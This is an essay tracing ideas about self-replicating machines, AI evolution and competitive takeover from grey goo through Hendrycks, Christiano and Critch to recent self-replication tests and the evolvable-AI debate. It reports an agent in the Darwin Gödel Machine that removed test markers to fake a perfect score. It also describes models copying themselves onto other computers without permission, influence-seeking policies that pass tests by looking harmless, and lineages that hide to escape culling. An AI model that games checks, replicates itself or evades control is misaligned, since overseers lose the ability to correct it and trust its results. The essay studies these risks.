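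Heat is another limit, because taking living matter apart and rebuilding it releases energy. In a 2000 paper that suggested "global ecophagy" as a more exact name for grey goo, Freitas estimated that replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need some 20 months to consume all life on Earth, and that faster ones would be detected sooner by their heat. That is much longer than two days and would give people time to respond, but they would still need an effective defence.

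Drexler's more realistic worry was competition. He imagined artificial plants that used sunlight as efficiently as solar cells and crowded out real plants, and tough artificial bacteria that spread like pollen. These replicators would not have to evolve, because their designers would already have given them the advantage. They would spread like the rabbits that arrived in Australia with all the traits they needed.

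The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley doubted that anyone could build an assembler. He argued that its fingers would be too fat to work in so small a space and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes in living cells already put molecules together precisely. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, which limits what they can make.

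By 2004 Drexler had come to think that grey goo was irrelevant even if assemblers were possible. According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued in the journal *Nanotechnology* that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. They described a factory in which tiny machines, all fixed in place, make small parts and pass them to larger machines for assembly. Such a factory could make another factory, so production could still grow exponentially, but only as long as people supplied power, instructions and the right chemicals. It could not move, run on natural materials or accumulate small mutations.

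This removes the main commercial reason for building free-living replicators, and with it the most likely route to an accident. Someone could still build them on purpose, and Phoenix and Drexler recommended a ban. They were more worried about weapons that don't replicate, which would be easier to make and would attract more money. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler called the old scenario "an obsolete distraction" and complained that one newspaper had reported him as saying both that there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and that it could produce powerful weapons.

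### Artificial organisms that change

The physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alietta Belin were more concerned about replicators that evolve. In *Artificial Life* (1990), published in a conference volume the following year, they predicted that within 50 to 100 years people would create organisms that reproduce and develop beyond their original design. Their first example was the computer virus. They listed eight properties of living things and found that viruses already had most of them, even a metabolism of sorts, since a virus uses its host's electricity. But a random change to a virus's code nearly always destroyed it, so in practice viruses improved only when programmers rewrote them. Farmer and Belin expected that someone would eventually write one robust enough to evolve by itself.

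Farmer and Belin thought artificial life would come because it would be profitable. A NASA study had concluded that 100 tonnes of equipment on the Moon would be enough to start an aluminium mine whose machines built more machines. At first people would edit the designs of such machines for their own purposes, and later the machines might edit the designs themselves. Farmer and Belin called this Lamarckian and illustrated it with a giraffe that decides its offspring would do better with longer necks and engineers them that way.

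Military uses frightened Farmer and Belin most. Once armies had self-reproducing war machines, people might agree to dismantle them but be unable to. Selection makes this problem worse than Farmer and Belin said. Suppose that a million such machines include 100 that inherit a tendency to hide. If people destroy all the others, the survivors need only 14 doublings to pass a million again, and now nearly all of them hide, so people can no longer cull them. Antibiotics have the same effect on bacteria when they leave the resistant ones alive.

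Even so, Farmer and Belin did not want to stop the research. They thought artificial life could be humanity's most beautiful creation, and that shunning it without deeper thought would be shallow. They hoped that greater intelligence might bring more enlightened behaviour. That hope is hard to reconcile with their own warning that artificial organisms will take their character from the forces that create them, because a machine built by an army could become very intelligent and still be good mainly at war.

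### Dependence without a revolt

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, murdered three people and injured 23 with homemade bombs over 17 years. Newspapers printed his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), after he threatened to kill again. Its argument about intelligent machines takes up only a few paragraphs, and a reader can assess it without accepting anything else he wrote.

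Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people. He expects people to let machines make more of their decisions because the machines' decisions bring better results. He doesn't expect people to hand over power deliberately, or machines to seize it. As society grows more complicated, the decisions that keep it running become too complex for any human to make sensibly. The machines are then in effective control, and people can't turn them off, because doing so "would amount to suicide".

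In this argument, people can come to depend on machines without making a mistake, even if the machines have no desires. Suppose that the people who run a power grid make ten bad decisions in every thousand and a machine would make one. Handing control to the machine prevents nine bad decisions per thousand, so it is the right choice. A generation later, the grid is more complicated, nobody has practised running it, and people would make 200 bad decisions per thousand. The machine still makes one, so taking back control would now add 199 bad decisions per thousand instead of nine.

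The people in Forster's story die because their Machine breaks down, whereas Kaczynski thinks people have lost their freedom even though their machines keep working. His argument also goes further than the one in *Erewhon*. The Victorians depended on steam engines, but many engineers understood them and could tell when one was running badly. People who can't follow a machine's decisions may be unable to tell whether those decisions still serve them.

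But the drift is not inevitable. Airlines make pilots practise flying by hand, and a society could pay to maintain similar skills in other fields, although competition would tempt firms to skip the expense. Depending on something we can't turn off is also not always bad. A large city would soon be uninhabitable without its water pumps, but few people feel enslaved by them. The danger of depending on machines that make decisions lies in what those decisions aim at, and Kaczynski says nobody can guess how such machines would behave.

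He also considers what happens if humans stay in charge. A tiny elite would then control the large systems and no longer need anyone else's work. They might exterminate everyone else, persuade them to stop having children, or look after them so thoroughly that they became "domestic animals". Butler had used the same comparison, but with machines as the keepers. This part of the argument may be the more important one, because it means that keeping machines under human control would not be enough to protect most people.

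Kaczynski's remedy was to destroy industrial society, but if people depend on machines so completely that switching them off would be suicidal, as he argued, then destroying them would be suicidal too. He admitted that a sudden collapse would kill many people, because the population had grown too large to feed itself without advanced technology.

### How Joy joined the two fears

In 1997 the historian George Dyson took the title of his book *Darwin among the Machines* from Butler. Dyson traced the idea of machine evolution through Butler, von Neumann and Barricelli, whose experiments few people then remembered, and suggested that an intelligence nobody had designed might be emerging from the world's computer networks. He remarked that everything people do to make networks easier to operate also makes it easier for networks to operate people. He wrote that he was on the side of nature, but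 that "nature, I suspect, is on the side of the machines".

Dyson's remark about networks connects replication with dependence, since people copy the programs they find useful and then arrange their lives around them. But it is hard to think of an observation that would show whether a worldwide network had a mind. Dyson wrote with more fascination than alarm.

Kaczynski's passage alarmed Joy, who was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had written software used by engineers worldwide. Markoff (2000) noted in a news report that this background made him an unlikely critic of technology. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recalls reading the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which names Kaczynski as its author only on the next page. Joy considered Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, and one of the bombs had badly injured a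 friend of Joy's, but he felt he had to face the argument. He found support for it in Moravec, who expected competing robot industries to drive the price of energy and space beyond what humans could afford.

Joy added that robots, engineered organisms and Drexler's assemblers can all copy themselves, whereas "a bomb is blown up only once". Building a nuclear weapon also takes rare materials and closely guarded information. Joy feared that the new technologies would need only knowledge, so that a small group or even one person could cause mass destruction.

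He connected the two fears by arguing that a series of small advances, each sensible in itself, adds up to great power and great danger. The drift into dependence that Kaczynski described would explain why people keep taking the next step, and self-replication would explain why they could not undo the last one. But the two fears are less closely connected than this suggests, and a remedy for one might do nothing about the other. A machine can make people dependent without copying itself, and grey goo would be just as dangerous to people who had never relied on a machine.

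Joy proposed relinquishment, meaning that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision in 1969 to abandon biological weapons, which led to an international treaty. He also wanted inspections and an oath for scientists like the one doctors take. The precedent is less encouraging than he hoped, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly built up an enormous biological weapons programme. Inspectors would find it even harder to police research that needs neither large buildings nor rare materials. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the philosopher Max More called the proposal unrealistic and accused Joy of ignoring people who had thought about these dangers for years.

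### Whether society adapts in time

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid also replied in 2000, in "A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists". They thought Joy had predicted how technology would change but assumed that society would stay the same. Thomas Malthus had made the same mistake two centuries earlier, when he predicted that population would outgrow the food supply. Farming and society changed together, and the famine he expected did not come. Brown and Duguid argued that such warnings can help prevent what they predict, because people act on them. They pointed to genetically modified food, which had looked unstoppable until public opposition held it back.

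This is a good answer to anyone who thinks technology follows a fixed course, but it works best for dangers that develop slowly and that people can foresee. Farmers had generations to prove Malthus wrong, but people would have less time to respond to a fast replicator.

Society can adapt to a technology by changing it or by getting used to it. When shoppers refused modified food, people changed the technology. But when Joy asked his friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, about Kurzweil's prediction that humans would merge with robots, Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. In Kaczynski's argument, people become dependent by getting used to each change, so the fact that society adapts cannot count against his argument until we know which kind of adaptation is happening.

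The sceptics were right about the outcome of nanotechnology, as nobody has built a free-living assembler. By the time of Open Philanthropy's notes on Drexler's work (2015), the word "nanotechnology" often referred to materials science that had little to do with his proposal. *Engines of Creation* won over the statistician Cosma Shalizi around 1990, but he had lost faith in its vision by 2004. In *Nanotechnology* (1995, revised July 2026), an online notebook page, he writes that molecular technology exists and keeps improving, but has turned out wet and chemical instead of rigid and mechanical. He still admires the book and thinks real nanotechnology would have come later without it, if at all.

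But this is weak evidence for Brown and Duguid's reason, because the engineering never got far enough for society to have to adapt to grey goo. Drexler was right that molecular machines are possible, since every living cell is full of them. He was also right in 2004 that a useful factory does not have to be able to replicate uncontrollably.

Joy's warning that knowledge alone might be enough applies much better to biology than to assemblers. In 2002 researchers in New York State made infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, using short pieces of DNA ordered by post.

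## How AI risk thought set selection aside and took it up again

Joy feared machines that copy themselves. The writers who turned AI safety into a field over the following decade mostly worried about a single, very capable AI with a badly chosen goal. This worry combined Wiener's warning with Good's intelligence explosion, and natural selection had little part in it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, explained why in a blog post.

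### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, was replying to Perry Metzger, who had said that getting rid of Darwinian evolution would be like getting rid of gravity. Metzger expected selection pressure wherever several competitors with limited resources can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky thought the useful question was how much pressure, and he answered it with an equation named after George Price. In its simple form it reads:

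Δz̄ = cov(w, z) / w̄

- z is a trait of one individual, such as its height. For a feature that an individual either has or lacks, z is 1 or 0.
- z̄ is the average of z across the population, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next.
- w is an individual's fitness, the number of offspring it leaves, and w̄ is the average fitness.
- cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, and zero if there is no such tendency either way.

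Suppose half the companies in a group are reckless (z = 1) and half are careful (z = 0). Each reckless company founds three new ones, and each careful company founds two. The average fitness is 2.5 and the covariance between fitness and z is 0.25, so the reckless share rises by 0.25 / 2.5, or 0.1, from 50% to 60%. After ten generations, more than 98% of companies would be reckless.

But the simple equation assumes that offspring have the same trait as their parents, and Yudkowsky doubted that this holds for companies. Much of a company's character comes from the people who run it, and a company that founds another cannot give it a copy of its chief executive. Suppose that only one new company in five takes after its parent, while the character of the rest depends on the managers they hire, half of whom are reckless. The share of reckless companies then rises to 52% in the first generation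 and levels off at about 52.5%.

Companies have also had very few generations. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene that gives a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread. If a company took 20 years to produce offspring, that would be more than 15,000 years. Yudkowsky estimated that real companies have had ten generations at most, which he said is too few for selection to build anything complicated. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer, and a complex feature may take hundreds of bits to specify. If half of all companies go bankrupt in each generation, ten generations of bankruptcies supply about ten bits, and the people who design companies have to supply the rest.

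Drexler's replicators would copy themselves far more accurately than companies do, but Yudkowsky thought they would hardly evolve either. Their designers could encrypt the building instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble all of them, which would leave almost no useful variation. The replicators would also run out of material long before 768 generations, since by Drexler's figures they would outweigh the Earth after 138 doublings.

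One reader commented on the post that a dangerous change can be very simple. Suppose someone builds nanobots that keep replicating until a separate switch stops them. A single mutant with a broken switch could start an unlimited spread, even though selection has produced nothing new. This objection seems right. Yudkowsky showed that selection is a poor way to design things, but he left open whether selection matters when people do the designing and it only affects which of their designs spread.

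### One AI without rivals

Selection also needs a population. In the decade after the post, Yudkowsky tried to give Good's argument a firmer basis in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He thought the main question was the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence an AI gains by using what it already has to improve itself. If the returns are high enough, a project with a slight lead could soon leave all the others far behind.

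Selection cannot act on a single AI with no rivals, because the trait does not vary and the covariance in Price's equation is therefore zero. What happens to people depends on that AI's goal, so it made sense to study how to give an AI the right goal and to set evolution aside.

In the blog posts that became Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky argued that one AI could overtake the rest of the world very quickly. The economist Robin Hanson instead expected improvements to spread among many competing groups, as they usually had before. Hanson had been thinking about competition between artificial minds since the early 1990s.

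### Uploads that compete for work

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, supposed that uploading human minds, as Moravec had imagined, might be easier than designing an intelligent machine from scratch. He thought the ease of copying uploads would matter most. A copy does not have to grow up or go to school, so the number of uploads could increase as fast as factories could make computers to run them and investors would pay for them.

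In Hanson's example, contract lawyers earn $100 an hour, and one uploaded lawyer would find life worth living on $10. She agrees to be copied again whenever pay is above $10, so pay falls towards that level and many of the contract lawyers still working are her copies. Only a few people like her are needed for this to happen across a whole profession.

An uploaded mind, unlike Yudkowsky's companies, passes on all its values when it is copied, so Hanson expected values to evolve quickly. The uploads that spread would be willing to work for little and see the end of one copy as no worse than forgetting a party. Investors could speed this up by lending first to people who already felt this way, so part of the process would be deliberate breeding. But Hanson didn't expect uploads to end up as poor as possible, because those who copied themselves recklessly would lose out in the long run to those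 who invested well.

He was fairly cheerful about this. He expected total wealth to grow, so ordinary people who owned shares could stop working and still get richer. He preferred taxing uploads to banning them, and thought people who refused to copy themselves would leave "a rich but marginalized lineage".

*The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, started from similar uploads and described two much worse outcomes. In one, uploads save money by buying arithmetic, language and eventually decisions from specialised modules, until nothing conscious is left. Bostrom called the result an uninhabited society, however rich and clever it might be. In the other, minds stay conscious but give up humour, love and games because endless dull work pays better. He considered whether play might survive as a way of showing off, like a peacock's tail, but thought that an auditor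 could check a mind's abilities using fewer resources.

Bostrom argued that nobody has good reason to trust evolution to preserve what people value, but he did not predict either outcome. He also distinguished two ways to be outcompeted. Minds that enjoy life might lose their resources and die out, or they might survive with a shrinking share of the world's wealth. If they start with half of that wealth and their holdings grow by 3% a year while those of their harder-working rivals grow by 5%, after a century they are 19 times richer, but their share has fallen to about 13%.

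Three years before Yudkowsky's post, Bostrom had considered encryption as a safeguard and found it insufficient because, although it stops copying errors, new kinds of mind could still arise through learning or new combinations of modules. Selection could also occur without new kinds of mind, because some people alive today would gladly give up leisure to make more copies of themselves.

Bostrom's alternative was to change which minds do well, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that enjoy life. A country that did this alone would fall behind countries that didn't, so he concluded that only a "singleton" could control evolution. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level, such as a world government or a very powerful AI. Bostrom therefore saw a dominant AI as one possible way to control selection, while Yudkowsky saw it as a reason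 to expect little selection. In both cases, the outcome for people depends on the dominant power's goals.

### Alexander's rats

*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) brought the argument to a much wider audience. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, took the name Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used it for any competition that makes people sacrifice something they value to keep up. Once everyone has made the sacrifice, they have all lost what they valued and no one has gained an advantage.

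In one of Alexander's examples, the first rats on an island have plenty to eat and spend their time making art. Their numbers grow until food runs short. Some rats then give up art to look for food, and because they survive slightly more often than the artists in each generation, eventually no artists are left. Alexander sees the same pattern in arms races and in industries where an employer who raises wages would go bankrupt.

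He gives several reasons why human life has not gone the same way. Resources are still plentiful, and there are physical limits, such as how fast people can have children. Companies have to please customers and attract workers, and people can agree on rules and enforce them. He expects technology to weaken all of these. For example, a coffee plantation that needs pickers has to offer them something, but it would not have to if robots picked the coffee.

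Alexander also discusses a Christian movement that urges its members to have as many children as possible. Suppose it starts with 2% of the population and its couples have eight children each, while other couples have two. If all the children stay in the movement, it will make up more than half the population after three generations. But if 80% of them leave, each couple has an average of only 1.6 children who stay, and the movement shrinks. Heredity is weak here, as it is in Yudkowsky's companies. Digital minds could avoid the problem, because an exact copy starts out with the same beliefs as the original.

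Alexander hoped for a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is strong enough to end the competition, a solution close to Bostrom's. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that he is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are completely selfish, and that the outlook improves if they are only 95% selfish. A little goodwill makes it easier to agree on rules, but when competition is as severe as on the rats' island, anyone who makes even a small sacrifice for others can be outcompeted.

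Later, in *Ascended Economy?* on Slate Star Codex, Alexander imagined one company that makes mining robots out of steel and another that uses mining robots to make steel. The two could keep trading with each other without any human customers.

### Selection inside training

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano applied a selection argument to how developers train AI systems. A training program tries many ways of behaving, which Christiano calls policies, and adjusts the system towards those that score well. Engineers do not write out the behaviour of a modern AI line by line. If a company trains an AI to handle complaints, a policy of helping customers scores well. A policy of gaining influence can score just as well if the AI understands its situation, because it must score well for the company to use it. Stricter tests may make matters worse, since the influence-seeking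 policies that pass them will be those best at looking harmless.

Christiano did not know how often training would produce such policies. Influence is useful for many different goals, which suggests that influence-seeking policies are common among possible policies. But training changes a system gradually, so the system might learn to do roughly what people want before it is sophisticated enough to gain anything by pretending.

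Calling this selection stretches the term, because an AI in training has no offspring and engineers decide what earns a high score. It is more like dog breeding by someone who sees the dogs only at shows. Once companies deploy these systems, though, the systems with the most influence can use it to gain more. Christiano also thought that the same problem would arise inside a single laboratory if progress were very fast, so expecting one dominant AI does not remove the problem.

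The other half of Christiano's post is about goals that are easy to measure. If a police force uses AI to reduce reported crime, for example, the AI may suppress complaints if that works better than preventing crime. Wiener had warned of wrong goals like this one but gave little reason to think people would persist with them. Christiano argues that they will because countries that slow down will fall behind economically and militarily.

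### Critch's automated companies

Andrew Critch returned to competition between companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" means that there are many powerful actors instead of one. In Critch's story, businesses buy software that advises managers and then replaces them. Businesses that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, and they sell goods to people so cheaply that nobody can show in court that the companies do harm. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on these companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

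Critch then retold the story with small changes. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, the banks automate too and regulators demand better reports, but countries with looser rules attract the business. People die out in every version, because competition pushes companies in the same direction whoever takes each step. Critch concluded that aligning one AI or shutting down one company would not be enough, and that people might have to reduce the competition itself. The retellings clarify that his mechanism does not depend on these details, but they are not evidence of how likely the outcome is, because Critch chose how each version ends.

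Yudkowsky's objection is much weaker against companies that have replaced their chief executives with software than against ordinary ones, because software can be copied and a person cannot. Selection also has very little to add. Engineers supply the software, which leaves only the yes-or-no choice of whether a company keeps a person in charge of it, a single bit of information.

### Hendrycks and Butler

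Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, based the argument explicitly on Lewontin's conditions. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, gives two premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens people's safety measures.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
3. The most influential AIs will therefore probably be selfish.

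Suppose that one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can and has some extra options, so it will usually earn more. Other companies will then copy it. The argument follows much the same course as Butler's letter to The Press:

| Butler (1863) | Hendrycks (2023) |
|---|---|
| Machines improve much faster than plants and animals | Many generations of AI could pass within minutes |
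| People keep giving machines more power to act by themselves | Companies and governments let AIs make more decisions, with less checking |
| More and more people spend their lives serving machines | Those who refuse to hand over decisions lose to competitors |
| Machines will surpass humans | AIs will surpass humans |
| Machines will be kind, because they need people | AIs will be selfish, and may eventually not need people |
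| People should destroy every machine | People should design AIs' motives carefully, limit what AIs can do and build institutions that encourage cooperation |

Competition between manufacturers already appears in *Erewhon*, but Hendrycks treats rival companies and armies as the whole environment in which AIs succeed or fail. He also points out that an AI can spread by only appearing useful, a kind of deception absent from Butler's account. Hendrycks expects selection to favour AIs that serve themselves, whereas Butler's machines multiply because they serve people.

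The second premise is hard to apply because Hendrycks defines selfishness so broadly. His definition covers any behaviour that helps an AI spread at others' expense, whatever the AI intends, and he says that an AI that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, also counts an AI as selfish if it helps people develop more intelligent AIs that they understand less well. An obedient AI could do both on its owner's orders, so the spread of such behaviour would not establish Hendrycks's conclusion that AIs would have "no motivation to cooperate with humans".

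One of Hendrycks's own examples supports the opposite conclusion. People abandoned the web browser Internet Explorer because it was slow and insecure, and its successors spread by giving users what they wanted. Boudry and Friederich reply that selection of this kind is closer to breeding than to natural selection.

Hendrycks also says that any similarity between one generation of AIs and the next is enough for heredity. That may satisfy Lewontin's condition, but it does not answer Yudkowsky's question of how much similarity there is. Selection achieved almost nothing when one new company in five resembled its parent. Copied software resembles its original far more reliably, but it is less clear how much of an AI's character survives when developers train a new model from scratch.

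### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes an argument that holds even if no AI is selfish or seeks power. Its starting point is that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but the paper gives more weight to the fact that these systems have always needed people. About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so businesses can hardly do without workers or customers.

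AI could remove that need. Companies would use machines instead of workers, and governments funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to citizens. Problems in one system would also spread to the others, for example if companies used their new wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Human skills might decline even before AI could replace them, because someone who expects software to do all translation in ten years has little reason to train as a translator.

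Competition keeps this going because people and institutions that resist lose their place to those that don't. The results resemble Bostrom's two ways of being outcompeted. In the milder case, people stay rich while their share of economic power shrinks. In the more extreme case, AIs bid up the price of land and energy until people cannot afford necessities.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. The criticism is fair for scenarios in which society breaks down along the way, because a country whose economy and government were failing might also stop building better AI. It is weaker against the milder case, in which the economy thrives throughout.

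### Why the argument came back

The ease of copying software doesn't explain the timing of the revival, because Hanson's argument already depended on it in 1994. Easy copying strengthens the argument, since 768 generations would take only 32 days if each lasted an hour. But this was equally true of software in 2007, when Yudkowsky dismissed selection among companies and nanodevices, and in 2023.

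Another possible cause is that developers began to train AI systems instead of programming their behaviour by hand. This could explain Christiano's post, which followed several years of success with trained systems, but not Alexander's argument, which doesn't depend on how anyone builds AI. Even Christiano wrote that his concern did not rest on the details of training and would also apply if engineers improved an automated company by trial and error.

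The number of competing developers is a better explanation, at least for the later works. Critch wrote about many powerful actors, and Hendrycks argued directly against the expectation that one AI would suddenly take control. Hendrycks wrote in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when other companies were hurrying to release their own chatbots. But Critch's post came well before that rush, and in 2014 Alexander still thought a single superintelligence might win and hoped it would. The race between companies cannot have started the revival, though it probably made the argument more convincing.

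The later writers also knew the earlier work. Alexander quoted Bostrom and borrowed from Hanson, Critch listed Alexander's essays among the forerunners of his own idea, and Kulveit and colleagues cited Hanson, Alexander and Christiano. The argument had stayed in circulation even while most work on AI safety was about design.

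## Whether AI systems now reproduce, vary and escape human selection

When Hendrycks made his selection argument in March 2023, nobody had shown a language model making a working copy of itself. Since then, researchers have gathered evidence on each of Lewontin's conditions, and a dispute has developed over who does the selecting.

### Copying with and without people

People copy AI models routinely. A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and a company runs more copies of the file as it gains customers. Each copy is exact, and the copying counts as reproduction even though people do it. It is an open question whether a model can also copy itself without people, as if red clover could reproduce without the bumblebees that pollinate it.

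Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, tested two models whose weights anyone can download. Meta's model made a separate working copy of itself in 50% of trials, and Alibaba's did so in 90%. In a follow-up study in 2025, 11 of 32 systems succeeded, including some small enough to run on a personal computer. The systems in these tests already had access to their weights and a suitable computer, so the tests did not cover the harder task of obtaining them.

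The UK AI Security Institute (2025) tested the harder parts of self-replication in *RepliBench*, such as obtaining computing power and keeping a copy running. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and in nine on the hardest versions. Models struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last. The institute concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but were improving quickly.

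A model that can do each step of reproduction may still rarely complete the whole process. If reproduction takes five steps and a model manages each one half the time, it completes all five in only about 3% of attempts. But if it keeps trying at that rate, it has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, unless somebody notices the failures and stops it.

Models have improved a great deal since early 2025. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels cite a newer test in which language models exploited weaknesses in other computers and copied themselves onto them without permission. The three add that this ability did not evolve, though they think it could allow evolution to start.

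A lineage of AI systems that copy themselves lasts only if it replaces its losses. Suppose each system that survives long enough makes two copies. If defenders delete 60% of copies before they can reproduce, each system leaves 0.8 successors on average, and after 20 generations about 1% of the original number remain. If defenders delete only 40%, each leaves 1.2, and the population grows 38-fold in the same time. In published tests, models have made copies of themselves, but the tests haven't shown a population sustaining itself while people try to remove it.

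### Families of models

The evidence for variation and heredity is much stronger. Developers usually make a model by training an existing one further for some purpose, or by merging several into one. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing them. Judging by the descriptions published with the models, members of the same family resembled one another more than they resembled outsiders, as heredity requires. But two models with the same parent tended to be more alike than parent and offspring. Developers produce this pattern, which random mutation wouldn't, by changing models quickly and in similar directions.

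Models can also pass on traits that nobody intended to transmit. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a model to favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. When they trained another model on those numbers, it came to favour owls too, although the lists never mentioned owls. The preference carried over only if both models had started from the same base model or a very similar one. An AI can therefore pass on some of its character to a closely related model trained on its output, but perhaps much less to a new model that a company trains from scratch.

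*Instrumental succession* compares the training of language models with Lamarckian inheritance, because the words and phrases that people use often become part of the model. In this comparison the model inherits from people, so this is not yet descent from one machine to another.

AI systems can also take useful parts from unrelated lines, as cornet makers did. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Müller and his co-authors think a language model could go further and work out what it needs in order to replicate, then find code that provides it.

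The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues described in 2025, combines variation, heredity and reproduction in one system. It keeps an archive of coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and repair software. The system picks an agent from the archive, has it modify its own code, tests the result and adds working versions to the archive, where they can become parents. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the best score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of programming problems in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model behind the agents stayed the same throughout, so they inherited only better tools and working methods.

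One descendant agent cheated to get a perfect score by removing the markers in its records that the test used to detect whether it had made up its use of a tool. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, cite this as a warning about tests that don't measure what their designers want.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI*, published in *PNAS* in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry define evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules or conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They think present trends may soon produce it. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. The Darwin Gödel Machine fits the breeder scenario, because everything in it evolved to pass tests that people had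 chosen. Ray's Tierra was an ecosystem in this sense, though a confined one.

*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, also argues that the usual debate focuses on the wrong milestone, human-level intelligence. AI that evolves could become dangerous well before reaching it, because an organism can exploit another without being cleverer. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates the mammals it infects.

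Müller and his co-authors' most important claim is that imperfect control selects for resistance to control, just as a cull of self-reproducing war machines would favour the ones that hide. They therefore want reproduction to remain under complete, central human control.

The mechanism is real, but control doesn't have to be perfect to work. Smallpox vaccination never reached everyone, yet it ended the disease because each case came to cause fewer than one new case on average. A lineage that leaves 0.8 successors per member will usually die out before it produces many variants. Resistance is a danger mainly when control is too weak to shrink the population, or when a very large population already includes resistant members. AI would be harder to control than smallpox in at least one respect, because someone can store a copy of a program for years and then run it again.

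Müller and colleagues also deny that farming is a reassuring precedent. Farmers have selected animals for traits such as more milk or a different coat, which don't help an animal escape. AI companies select for intelligence, which might help a system escape. Successful selection could therefore weaken human control over which systems reproduce.

Inherited learning speeds up the evolution of AI systems because a new agent can start with everything in its predecessor's files. Developers or other AI systems can also design improvements without waiting for a useful random change.

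### The case for domestication

Boudry and Friederich apply their distinction between breeding and blind selection to AI. They think an evolutionary process becomes less like evolution in the wild as intelligent planning directs more of it. For now, companies, regulators and customers mostly want obedient, helpful AI. Boudry and Friederich fear only feral AI, which would reproduce outside human control.

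Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, applies this to the evidence in *Evolvable AI*. He counts the Darwin Gödel Machine as breeding, because people chose its coding tests and none of its agents reproduced in the wild. He also points out that programmers have been selecting chess computers for ability for decades, yet they are no harder to control now that they can beat any grandmaster. This is good evidence that ability doesn't automatically bring a desire to dominate, but it is weaker evidence about AI agents. A chess computer can only choose moves, while an agent that writes code and uses the internet has many more ways to get around a restriction.

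Müller and his co-authors object that control is no longer centralized. Anyone can copy and modify a model with downloadable weights. Even if its developer selected for docility, a platform may select for holding users' attention, and criminals for skill at attacking computers. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still human selection, as when thousands of medieval farmers shaped crops without a central plan. He adds that breeders' varied tastes make it less likely that every lineage will turn out selfish. If criminals breed a harmful AI, he argues, the harm comes from their intentions, as the harm from cigarettes comes from companies that want to sell them.

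This answer works for a criminal who knows what he wants, but less well for what Darwin called unconscious selection. Suppose users tend to return to whichever chatbot flatters them most. None of them asked for flattery, and many would say they disliked it, but the company sees that flattering versions keep customers and builds the next model from those. People make all the choices, yet the trait spreads whether or not they want it. Regulators can respond by changing what companies may sell, which would be much harder with a feral lineage, so Boudry's distinction still matters for deciding what to do.

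The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and his co-authors take deceptive behaviour in existing models as a sign that people choosing between models may not be able to tell which ones are safe. Boudry thinks that these models, when given a scenario about a rogue AI, are continuing the story by writing what a rogue AI would do. A Darwinian explanation would require deceptive systems to outcompete honest ones over many generations, whereas AI companies try to train deception out.

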